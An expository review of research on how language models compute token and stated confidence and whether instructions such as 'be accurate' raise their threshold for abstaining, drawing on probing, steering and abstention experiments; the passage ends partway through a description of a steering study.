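# How language models represent and act on instructions about their own confidence, and whether "be accurate" works as a higher confidence threshold

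## What a confidence threshold is, and what else "be accurate" could change

Large language models are neural networks that answer questions by predicting text one piece at a time. They can state a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so developers and users want them to decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong. A model's confidence threshold is the level of confidence below which it declines. With a threshold of 75%, it answers when it estimates its chance of being right at more than 75%, and otherwise replies "I don't know" or something similar.

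*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of a confidence threshold to Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a classifier should refuse a case, by weighing the penalty for a mistake against the penalty for a refusal. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the same reasoning applies to exams. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points and a blank scores nothing, then answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above t. Few chatbot users specify a threshold or a penalty, and instead they write "be accurate" or "do not guess" and hope for much the same effect.

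It is hard to tell from a model's replies alone whether "be accurate" raises its confidence threshold, because several different changes in the model would all look like greater care. To tell these changes apart, we need some idea of how a sentence in a prompt can affect an answer.

### How an instruction reaches the answer

A model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, both describe what follows as a residual stream: a running vector at each token's position, which every layer of the network reads and adds to. In each layer, components known as attention heads look back over the vectors at earlier positions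 and add some of what they find to the vector at the current one. A feed-forward network then works on the result at that position alone. After the last layer, a matrix W converts the final vector h into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits z = Wh into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A decoding procedure picks the next token, either by taking the most probable one or by drawing at random from the model's probability distribution. The procedure adds that token to the text, and the model calculates a new distribution for the token after it.

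Training fixes a model's matrices before anyone types a prompt, so the words "be accurate" can change only the activations, which are the vectors computed at the positions of those words and at later positions that attention heads carry information to. If a model has a confidence threshold, it is a regularity in how activations lead to an answer or to an "I don't know", not a separate setting, and an instruction can move it only by changing the activations. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the instruction can also act through the reasoning text, but the same calculation produces every token of that text.

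This matters for measuring confidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, and only three tokens could plausibly start its reply: "Canberra" with a logit of 2, "Sydney" with 1, and "I", the beginning of "I don't know", with 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of .67, .24 and .09. If an instruction adds 2.5 to the logit of "I" only, the probabilities become .33, .12 and .55, and a model that always picks the most likely token now declines to answer. Anyone who used the probability of "Canberra" to measure the model's confidence would conclude that its confidence had halved, even though "Canberra" is still 2.7 times as probable as "Sydney".

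Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* by measuring confidence in a separate run where the model had no option to abstain.

### Measuring confidence

Their experiment also illustrates the two usual ways to measure confidence. They gave models factual questions with four options and recorded the probability of the chosen option's number, which is the token confidence. They then showed each model its own answer and asked for its stated confidence, which it gave by choosing one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each standing for a tenth of the probability scale.

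Token confidence and stated confidence are both imperfect measures of a model's confidence. Outside multiple choice, token confidence depends on phrasing. Liang and colleagues give the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which mean the same thing but use different tokens, so a model that is sure of the amount may still split its probability between them. Stated confidence is generated text, so an instruction that changes how a model talks may also change the confidence it states.

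A confidence signal can be good in two ways. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy, so a calibrated model is right about 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence. Discrimination is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the scale it uses. *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) describes two extreme cases in which a person has one without the other. A person who gets half the questions right and assigns 50% to every answer has perfect calibration but no discrimination. If the person instead assigns 41% to every right answer and 40% to every wrong one, calibration is very poor but discrimination is perfect, and a cut-off between the two values would screen out every wrong answer.

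So calibration determines whether an answer given 75% confidence has a 75% chance of being correct, while discrimination determines how well a threshold can separate correct answers from incorrect ones. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared models in English and in African languages, measuring the share of African-language questions a model could answer without exceeding its English error rate. Recalibrating the confidences with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to probabilities, improved calibration but left that share unchanged, because the curve changes the confidence values without changing the order in which they rank the answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) treats finding a more informative score, calibrating it and applying a threshold as three separate operations. An instruction might in principle affect any of them.

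### Ten questions

Abstention means declining to answer. Coverage is the share of questions a model answers, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on the questions it answers. A model might face ten questions with calibrated confidences of .95, .9, .85, .8, .7, .6, .5, .4, .3 and .2. Because the confidences are calibrated, their sum is the expected number of right answers if the model answers everything, which is 6.2 out of ten, or 62%.

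With a threshold of .75, the model answers only the first four questions. Coverage falls to 40%, the expected number of right answers is 3.5, and selective accuracy rises to 87.5%. With a threshold of .55 it would answer six questions, and 80% of those answers should be right; with .88 it would answer two, at 92.5%. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) plots error against coverage across the full range of thresholds, and objects to reporting only the accuracy on answered questions, because that leaves out the lost coverage. In the example, the six answers withheld at a threshold of .75 include 3.3 of the 3.8 expected errors, but also 2.7 of the 6.2 expected right answers.

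Now suppose the model withholds six answers at random. Coverage is again 40%, but the expected accuracy of the remaining answers is 62%, the same as when the model answered everything. The model makes fewer errors in total only because it answers fewer questions. A user who sees only the "I don't know" responses cannot distinguish this model from the one with the threshold.

An experimenter can distinguish selective from random withholding by asking for the withheld answers. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *I-CALM*, a study of prompts that encourage abstention. They let a model answer or abstain, then required a best guess wherever it had abstained. They could then compare the share of wrong answers withheld with the share of right ones. In the example, a threshold of .75 withholds roughly 87% of the wrong answers and 44% of the right ones, while random withholding removes 60%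 of each.

### Five things the instruction might do

Suppose that, with no instruction, the model in the example behaves as if its threshold were .55. It answers six questions, with an expected accuracy of 80%. Then someone adds "be accurate".

Ideally, "be accurate" raises the threshold, say to .75. The model then stops answering the questions where its confidence is .7 or .6 and answers only the four where it is higher. It has no new information, so it would still get 62% if forced to answer all ten questions.

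The instruction might instead improve the answers, perhaps because the model checks its first idea or works through more steps. If the chance of being right rises by .1 on each of the six weakest questions, and confidence rises by the same amount, forced accuracy increases to 68%. With the threshold still at .55, a seventh question now passes it, and the seven answers have an expected accuracy of 80%, the same as before. Selective accuracy can therefore stay the same while the model improves, because the model now answers questions it used to decline.

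The instruction could also change the confidence signal and leave the rule as it is. If it lowered every confidence by .2 without affecting which answers are right, only the first four questions would still exceed .55, and these are the same four that a threshold of .75 would have selected from the original confidences. The instruction could instead make the signal better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which would raise selective accuracy without reducing coverage.

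The model might also refuse more often regardless of its confidence, because "be accurate" resembles contexts in which training favoured refusals. If it dropped two of its six answers at random, its coverage would fall and its accuracy would not improve on average.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested four small open models, each at three training stages, on short factual questions. The prompt told them to abstain if their probability of being right was below 75%. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% slightly lowered abstention, by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. The few answers the models still gave were right 81 to 84% of the time, compared with 35 to 61% when the same models had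 to answer every question. The added line seems to have made the models far more selective without making them follow the threshold in the prompt. A rise in abstention is therefore poor evidence that a model has followed a stated threshold, even if the model abstains mostly on questions it would get wrong.

Finally, the instruction might change only the wording. The model would give the same six answers but add "I believe" or "to the best of my knowledge", or drop such phrases so that the answers sound authoritative.

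The table lists the predictions for the ten questions, starting from 60% coverage, 80% selective accuracy and 62% forced accuracy. The last column covers the confidence a model states in a given answer, assuming the model reports whatever signal it has.

| Effect of "be accurate" | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Accuracy when forced to answer | Stated confidence in a given answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
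| Threshold rises to .75 | Falls to 40% | Rises to 87.5% | Stays at 62% | Same |
| Answers improve | Rises to 70% | Stays at 80% | Rises to 68% | Rises where answers improve |
| Confidence signal drops by .2 | Falls to 40% | Rises to 87.5% | Stays at 62% | Falls |
| Reluctance unrelated to confidence | Falls to 40% | Stays at 80% | Stays at 62% | Same |
| Only the wording changes | Stays at 60% | Stays at 80% | Stays at 62% | May change, with nothing behind it |

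The rows for a higher threshold and a lower signal differ only in the last column, stated confidence. That column is the least reliable, since a change of wording alone can also shift it. Stated confidence also has to be compared question by question, because averages over the answers given can mislead. When the threshold rises from .55 to .75, the average confidence of the answers given rises from .80 to .875 as the less confident answers drop out, even though the model is no surer of any answer that remains.

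More than one row can apply at once. An instruction could make a model reason longer, get more answers right and abstain more often on the rest. A model can also be careful by answering more vaguely, which doesn't fit well into any row. For example, a model unsure of a date can say "sometime in autumn". Whether that counts as a better answer, a partial abstention or a change of wording depends on how the experimenter scores it.

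### People who were paid to be accurate

Psychologists had met the same difficulty in people. Koriat and Goldsmith proposed that someone answering a question from memory judges how likely their best candidate answer is to be right, then volunteers it if that probability reaches a criterion that depends on the stakes. To test this, they gave 71 students at the University of Haifa the same 60 general-knowledge questions twice. The first time, the students had to answer every question and rate the probability that each answer was right. The second time, they could leave questions blank. One group won a shekel for each right answer and lost a shekel for each wrong one. The other group won the same amount for each right answer but lost ten shekels for each wrong one.

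The students withheld the answers they had been less sure of. Answers they volunteered in the second round had an average confidence of .89 in the first, against .29 for those they withheld. A single cut-off for each student reproduced 92% of the decisions to answer or not, and the average cut-off was .61 under the mild penalty and .84 under the harsh one. (With perfectly calibrated confidence, the best cut-offs for these payoffs would have been .50 and .91.) Among students who had to recall the answer rather than choose it from a list, accuracy rose from 46.7% in the forced round to 76.4% under the mild penalty and 88.1% under the harsh one in the second round. Hardly any of this gain came from better answers, since only about 1% of answers differed between the rounds and the changes were as often for the worse as for the better. Accuracy rose because students left out answers they were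 less sure of, but this also meant giving fewer right answers. After adjusting for an initial difference between the groups, students under the harsh penalty answered 39.1% of the questions correctly, against 44.6% for those under the mild one.

In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 30 students a mix of ordinary questions and deceptive ones, like "What is the capital of Australia?", which many people answer confidently but wrongly. The students used similar confidence cut-offs for both kinds, about .68 and .63. Being free to abstain raised their accuracy from 27.9% to 75.0% on the ordinary questions, but only from 11.8% to 21.0% on the deceptive ones, far short of the 50% they needed to break even. Abstaining helped little where confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct, and a higher threshold would likewise do little for a language model on questions it tends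 to get confidently wrong.

The study has two limits as a precedent for "be accurate". The first is that the students were told the sums of money at stake and could work out a sensible cut-off from them, whereas a general accuracy instruction doesn't specify a penalty for an error. The second, which concerns the identical rows in the table, is that the students rated their confidence only in the first round, before the payoffs applied. If the prospect of losing ten shekels made them doubt answers they had earlier trusted, the analysis would have recorded that doubt as a higher criterion.

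An experimenter can measure a language model's confidence again after adding the instruction, and can look for it in the activations as well as in the output. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict some property from activations, such as whether the answer is right. The activations may hold information that the output lacks. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a small model's sampled answers to a mathematics question all agreed on the same wrong result, while its internal state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. If a probe measured the same confidence with and without "be accurate", but the model answered fewer questions with the instruction, a drop in confidence would be unlikely to explain the change, provided the model's decision to answer depends on what the probe measures.

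Steering tests that proviso by adding a chosen direction to the activations and observing what the model does. Kumaran and colleagues computed their direction by subtracting the average activations on low-confidence questions from those on high-confidence ones. Patching replaces activations in one run with those from another. An experimenter can take the activations at a given layer and position from a run that included "be accurate", insert them into a run that did not, and check whether the model then abstains as it did in the first run.

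## The confidence signals inside a model

A model can apply a confidence threshold only to a quantity it computes that varies between questions. Researchers have found several such quantities. Models compute them at different points in the text, and some predict correctness much better than others.

### Confidence before, during and after an answer

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) measured confidence at three moments in models from the AI company Anthropic with up to 52 billion parameters.

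One measure was token confidence, the probability the model gave to its answer as it answered. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model's probabilities for the letters were well calibrated. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt, but it also depended on the format. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. This shows that a model can be well calibrated when choosing among candidate answers and still fail to reject them all when it should, although choosing "none of the above" isn't quite the same as abstaining.

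The researchers also measured confidence after the model had answered. They showed it a question with an answer it had produced, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability of the reply "true", which they called P(True). Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated. With examples it became reasonably calibrated, and it improved further on short-answer tasks when the prompt showed the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general. The researchers applied this threshold themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a model uses anything like P(True) when it decides whether to answer.

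The third measure, called P(IK) for "I know", was taken before the model answered. The researchers added an extra output to the network and trained it, along with the rest of the model, to predict from the question alone what share of 30 sampled answers would be right. They measured its discrimination with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the probability that a question the model can usually answer gets a higher P(IK) than one it usually can't. It is .5 for a signal no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

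After training on trivia questions, P(IK) scored .86 on new trivia and .93 on arithmetic, but only .61 on a story-completion task and .62 on mathematical word problems. It was often poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. P(IK) rose when the prompt included a relevant source document, so it reflected more than how hard the question looked. But because training altered the whole model, P(IK) shows what a model can learn to predict from a question, which may be more than a model computes without that training.

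Most of these models had only learned to predict text. The researchers also tested one trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses people prefer. Its token confidence was badly calibrated, but dividing its logits by 2.5 before the softmax largely fixed this on three tests. With two options, that division turns a probability of .95 into .76 and one of .9 into .71. Both answers would pass a threshold of .75 before the rescaling, but only the first would pass after it.

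### How a model produces stated confidence

Stated confidence is separate from these three measures. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) considered two hypotheses about how models produce it. The first, which they call just-in-time computation, is that a model works out its confidence only when asked, by looking back over the question and answer. The second, cached retrieval, is that the model routinely computes confidence while answering, stores it in its activations and retrieves it if a rating is needed later.

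The difference matters for an instruction like "be accurate", which doesn't ask for a confidence rating. If models computed confidence only when asked to rate it, a model told only to be accurate would have no such signal to compare with a threshold.

The main experiments tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers, on trivia questions. It answered 77% of them correctly. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a newline, instructions for choosing one of ten confidence phrases, and finally the word "Confidence" with a colon. Two tokens turned out to be important, the newline just after the answer and the final colon, where the network produces the rating. At the newline, the network has no information that a request for a rating will follow, because attention heads can't read later tokens.

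The researchers first tried steering the model's confidence. They took the average activations on 25 questions that the model had rated "Almost certain", subtracted the average on 25 rated "No chance", and added or subtracted a scaled version of this difference at one token and one layer. Steering at the newline raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon did too, most strongly in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the newline had no effect. The effect at the newline is evidence against the model computing confidence only at the final colon.

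The researchers used patching to test whether the newline holds enough information to produce a rating. They replaced the vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which made the model give its lowest rating to answers it had rated highly. They then restored the original vector at a single token and layer. Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the token after it recovered none. Restoring the final colon in the late layers recovered nearly all of it, as expected, because the network converts that vector directly into the rating.

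The researchers then tested whether the rating depends on the newline by replacing the newline's activations with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence questions, a method called mean ablation. This partly disrupted the ratings, most strongly at layer 25. The same replacement at the final colon began to affect the ratings after layer 30. Since the disruption and the recovery were both partial, some of the confidence information probably travels by other routes.

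These results could also mean that the newline stores the content of the answer and the model works out a rating from it later. To check, the researchers copied the newline's activations from one question to another, leaving the text of the question and answer unchanged. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the opposite swap raised the rating of a low-confidence one. The effect peaked at layer 26. Swaps between questions of similar confidence did not produce these shifts, even though they brought in just as much content from another question.

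Finally, the researchers blocked attention between chosen tokens to trace how confidence information moves through the prompt. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking attention from the final colon to the newline changed about 21%, mainly in layers 30 to 36. Blocking attention from the newline to the answer changed about 20%, in layers 22 to 28. The information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the newline and then to the final colon.

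In the longer prompt, blocking the last of these steps had no effect, perhaps because the more than one hundred tokens between the newline and the colon could relay the information. In that prompt, 50% of ratings changed when no later token could read the last token of the answer, but 20% changed when only the newline could read it.

Together, the experiments favour cached retrieval. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers. But ablating the newline in Magistral had no effect, probably because the written reasoning also carries the confidence information.

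They also asked whether the stored signal merely repeats the token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token log-probabilities, such as their average and minimum, together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The newline's activations explained a further 38%. The 38% figure comes from layer 40, well beyond the layers where interventions at the newline had the most effect, so it measures what an experimenter can read there rather than what the model uses. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that stated confidence only restates the token probabilities.

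The additional information did not make stated confidence more accurate. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of .75, compared with .71 for stated confidence. The researchers did not test whether telling the model to respond "confidently" or "uncertainly" changes the stored signal or only how the model converts it into a rating at the end.

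### Confidence in an answer, true or false

Models' stated confidence is often too high. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that inflate it in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models answered factual questions and then rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they substituted the right one and measured how much the gap between the logits of high and low ratings changed. They selected the cases where this gap shrank sharply and used gradients to estimate how much each connection contributed to the difference.

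In both models the important components were mostly in the middle and late layers. In Qwen, which has 36 layers, they were nearly all feed-forward networks in layers 24 to 35. In Llama, which has 28, they were feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 27 and two attention heads in layers 13 and 14. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, less than 1% of the total, removed 74 to 79% of the gap between high and low ratings.

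Zhao and colleagues then steered the ten highest-ranked components away from overconfidence while the models rated their answers. They measured the result with expected calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The error fell from .49 to .11 in Qwen and from .57 to .02 in Llama on a set of trivia questions. It fell less on a multiple-choice test, from .28 to .19 in Qwen and from .17 to .07 in Llama.

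The effects on calibration are large, but they don't show better discrimination. Platt scaling of the finished ratings also did slightly better than steering on Llama's trivia answers. Steering is mainly useful as evidence about where the inflation comes from.

A control experiment on Qwen tested what these components respond to. In one example, the model had wrongly answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. The researchers replaced that answer with "politician" (correct), "political leader" (the same meaning), "priest" (plausible but wrong) and "board game" (unrelated). Over many questions, all four kinds of replacement reduced the gap between high and low ratings by similar amounts, between 7.7 and 8.7 on the logit scale, and implicated mostly the same components. On these questions, the components supported high confidence in the model's original answer, and it made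 little difference whether the replacement was correct.

This finding comes from questions the researchers chose because substituting the right answer had reduced the model's confidence. When they repeated the search on cases where it had increased confidence, none of the original ten components appeared in the new top ten. So the circuit explains one kind of overconfidence, but not everything that goes into a confidence rating.

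In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared stated confidence with accuracy more directly, in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, they trained a probe on activations from a prompt that only asked for an answer to a math problem. Its predictions correlated at .80 with the share of 50 sampled answers that were right. A second probe, trained on a prompt that only asked for a confidence rating, predicted the stated confidence. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below .04 (0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction).

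The small cosine is limited evidence that the signals are separate, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and readings along perpendicular directions can still rise and fall together from question to question. The steering results are more informative. Adding the stated-confidence direction to Llama-3.1-8B raised its average rating on a multiple-choice test from 48.5 to 88.3 out of 100, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18.9. Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to set the amount of steering for each mathematics problem. Calibration error fell from 15 to 4 percentage points in Llama, from 35 to 3 in Mistral and from 36 to 11 in Qwen. The activations must therefore have contained information about accuracy that the models' ordinary ratings did not reflect.

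Miao and Ungar conclude that stated confidence is poor because the model fails to express what it already represents, and *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) interprets several of these studies the same way. This interpretation assumes that stated confidence is an attempt to report the chance of being right. It may instead mostly reflect something else, such as whether the model will stand by its answer.

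### Commitment and correctness

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested that possibility with an experiment in two phases. In the first phase, a model answered a question and then rated its answer in a separate call, without any mention of abstaining. In the second, it saw the question and its answer again and chose either to give the answer to a user or to abstain. This made it possible to compare how well the same confidence rating predicted two outcomes, whether the answer was right and whether the model later withheld it. For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated a gap:

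gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

Four models answered two sets of multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, giving eight combinations of model and question set. When the models stated their confidence by choosing one of ten phrases, the gap was positive in all eight, with a median of +.13. For calibrated token confidence, the median gap was +.018 and the gap was not reliably above zero. Token confidence also predicted correctness better, with AUROCs from .62 to .80, compared with .53 to .65 for the phrases.

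The gap for stated confidence persisted when Kumaran removed the second-phase prompt's warning to be careful. It also appeared in four reasoning models, with a median of +.16 across four sets of questions. But token confidence was no longer clearly the better guide to correctness in these models. Stated confidence did better in four of the seven combinations that allowed a comparison, perhaps because a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread across its written reasoning and hardly shows in the final answer token.

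The gap could be positive even if stated confidence carried information only about correctness. Suppose a model's calibrated confidences on many questions are spread evenly over the ten values used earlier, from .95 down to .2, and the model abstains whenever its confidence is below .55. Its confidence then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The same confidence predicts correctness less well, with an AUROC of .80, because some answers with a confidence of .8 are wrong and some with a confidence of .3 are right. The gap is therefore +.20.

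Kumaran raises this objection and responds with a further analysis. In the models without written reasoning, token confidence was the best available measure of the evidence for an answer. A regression in each combination separated stated confidence into a part that token confidence could predict and a remainder:

stated confidence = a + b × token confidence + residual

Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy measure of the evidence, the residual would predict neither abstention nor correctness. If stated confidence also included a readiness to commit that is unrelated to correctness, the residual would predict abstention but not correctness. The median AUROCs were .64 for abstention and .49 for correctness, which fits the second account. When Kumaran reversed the regression, the part of token confidence that stated confidence could not explain still predicted both outcomes,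 with median AUROCs of .63 for abstention and .69 for correctness.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because it assumes that the noise in a model's rating doesn't affect its later decision. If a model forms one noisy estimate of correctness after answering, and both the rating and the decision depend on it, the noise would shift both in the same direction. The residual would then predict abstention but not correctness, as Kumaran found. In several of the eight combinations, however, answers with a lower residual were right more often, which is harder to explain as noise.

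The residual analysis does not show whether the extra component of stated confidence is a readiness to commit or an error shared by the rating and the decision. The two are similar for anyone using a threshold, because in both cases the component affects abstention but does not help identify wrong answers.

Kumaran also tested whether the activations of Gemma 4 31B predicted its later decision on whether to abstain, using the token immediately after the answer, before the model saw the abstention prompt. A probe trained to predict the decision reached an AUROC of .94 at layer 38, while a probe trained to predict correctness levelled off at about .66. Some gap is expected, because the decision depends on the model and its prompt, while correctness also depends on facts that the model may not have learned. But the decision probe also outperformed the model's three confidence measures combined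 (the phrase, a number from 0 to 100 and the calibrated token confidence), which predicted the decision with an AUROC of about .82.

The questions also formed two clusters along the direction the decision probe used. The smaller cluster contained 15.7% of them, close to the 15.3% on which the model later abstained. Training a probe to separate two groups encourages such clusters, so they do not prove that the model had already decided. But they suggest that the model's state after an answer may be closer to a choice between committing and abstaining than to a graded estimate that is later compared with a threshold.

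To test for a causal effect, Kumaran built one steering direction from answers with high and low stated confidence and another from answers with high and low token confidence. The two overlapped, so a projection removed the shared part from the first:

v′ = v − (v · u)u

Here v is the stated-confidence direction and u is the token-confidence direction scaled to length 1, which makes v′ perpendicular to u. In the second phase, Kumaran added or subtracted v′ at the last token of the prompt, in individual layers from 31 to 40. Gemma 4 abstained more often when steered towards low confidence. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it already abstained rarely. Steering with the part of the token-confidence direction perpendicular to the stated-confidence direction also changed the abstention rate.

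So each direction could influence the decision without the other, at least in Gemma 4. Kumaran did not attempt this test in Gemma 3 because the two directions were too similar to separate, with a cosine similarity of about .80.

### A threshold on which signal?

"The model's confidence" is therefore several signals, and a threshold has to be a threshold on one of them or on some mixture. A mixture seems likely, since the earlier abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues also found that stated and token confidence each helped to predict when a model would abstain. A simple version would be a weighted average:

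score = w × token confidence + (1 − w) × stated confidence

The model would abstain when the score fell below its threshold. Suppose token confidence is .9 and stated confidence is .6 on question A, while on question B they are .6 and .85. With a threshold of .7, the model answers only A if the score is token confidence alone, only B if it is stated confidence alone, and both if it is the average of the two, which is .75 for A and .725 for B.

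An instruction could make the model withhold B either by raising the threshold to .74 or by leaving it at .7 and increasing the weight on token confidence to .8, which changes the scores to .84 and .65. An experimenter who saw only the replies to these two questions could not tell which had happened, but the effects would differ over many questions. In models where token confidence is the better guide to correctness, giving it more weight should improve discrimination. Raising the threshold doesn't change discrimination, and if the score consists largely of a readiness to commit, the model will withhold many right answers for each wrong one.

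Timing also limits which signals a threshold can use. The stored confidence that Kumaran and colleagues found and the state that predicted commitment in Gemma 4 both appear after an answer. A model that begins its reply with "I don't know" has not yet written an answer, so it can use only the information available at the end of the prompt, such as its probabilities for the possible first tokens. In Gemma 4, the probe for the later decision reached an AUROC of only .68 when Kumaran applied it at the end of the question. A model that drafts an answer or reasons in writing before it replies can also use the later signals, so "be accurate" may act on a different signal depending on whether the model has already produced a candidate answer.

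## How a model decides whether to answer

A model that computes a confidence signal may not use it to decide whether to answer. To test whether models do, Kumaran and colleagues ran a four-phase abstention study. In the first phase, models had to answer every question, so the researchers could measure confidence before abstaining was possible. In the second, models could abstain. In the third, the researchers steered one model's activations while it chose whether to answer, and in the fourth they told models what confidence threshold to apply.

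The main experiments used 1,000 factual questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones that ranged from plausible to absurd. One question asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and its options included Michael Sugeno (the right answer), Kazuo Tanaka and "Golden Gate". GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B each had to answer with a single digit and no written reasoning. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so their conclusions apply to models that already abstain fairly often.

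### An implicit threshold

In the first phase, GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. In the second, a fifth option let it abstain, and it abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. Compared with the first phase, it gave 63% fewer wrong answers but also 53% fewer right ones. Abstaining on the same number of questions at random would have reduced both by 57%.

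To find out what governed these decisions, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C × confidence + other terms), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Confidence here means the calibrated token confidence from the first phase. The other terms covered how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 attempts, how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, and the question's topic and wording. The implicit threshold is the confidence at which the model is as likely to abstain as to answer.

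| Model | Accuracy when forced to answer | Coverage when free to abstain | Selective accuracy | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 43.4% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 72.8% | 57.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 18.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 56.2% | 71.4% | 68% |

The selective accuracies in the table are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers. Kumaran and colleagues report higher figures for Gemma and Qwen, 60.5% and 73.1%, which don't match those shares.

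In GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times as much effect on abstention as any of the alternatives, but it left most of the decisions unexplained. A regression using confidence alone scored .11 on a scale where 0 means it does no better than guessing the overall abstention rate and 1 means it predicts every decision. Adding all the other terms raised the score only to .14.

The threshold of 77% is a rough estimate. The full regression gives that figure when every other term has its average value, but the regression on confidence alone gives 2.746 / 4.871, or 56%. The 77% is also a calibrated confidence, which the researchers computed by dividing GPT-4o's logits by 4.1. If the three rejected options are equally likely, it corresponds to a raw token probability of about 99.98%.

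The shift from abstaining to answering is also gradual. At 97% confidence, 20 points above the threshold, GPT-4o's predicted chance of abstaining is still about 27%. Random sampling doesn't explain this, because GPT-4o always gave its most probable option. It withheld some answers and gave others at the same measured confidence, so something else must have distinguished them. It may have applied a sharper threshold to a different signal, or to a mixture of signals that includes stated confidence.

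### A prompt that already urged caution

The prompt in the second phase told models to be "very careful", warned that some questions might have no correct option, and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry". So 77% is an estimate of GPT-4o's threshold under a cautionary instruction, and the study had no matching condition without one.

Kumaran later made that comparison in the experiment where a model sees its own earlier answer and either commits to it or abstains. GPT-4o abstained on 72.2% of the factual questions with similar cautionary wording and on 34.6% without it. Under both prompts, models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones in all eight combinations of model and question set.

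A few sentences of caution can therefore roughly halve how many questions a model answers, but it isn't clear that they do so by raising its threshold. The warning included the false claim that some questions had no correct option. A model that believed this claim would have reason to be less confident in every answer. If it assumed that one question in five had no correct option, a confidence of 77% would drop to about 62%. If the model then applied a threshold of 62% to its reduced confidence, an experimenter using the confidence measured in the first phase would infer a threshold of 77%. A plain "be accurate" includes no such claim, so its effect could be quite different.

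The layout of the choice also affects how often a model abstains. Gemma 3 27B abstained on 27% of questions when abstaining was a fifth option in the list. When Kumaran showed the model its own answer and let it commit or abstain, with nearly the same cautionary wording, it abstained on 68% of a larger set of the same kind of questions. An implicit threshold therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and Gemma's 38% might have been much higher with a different layout.

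### Steering the decision

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't show that one causes the other. In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues looked for a causal effect in Gemma, whose activations they could edit.

They built the steering direction from 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. The most probable answer had a large lead over the abstain option in 25 of them (high confidence) and a small lead in the other 25 (low confidence). They then steered Gemma at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time, while it answered 500 other questions.

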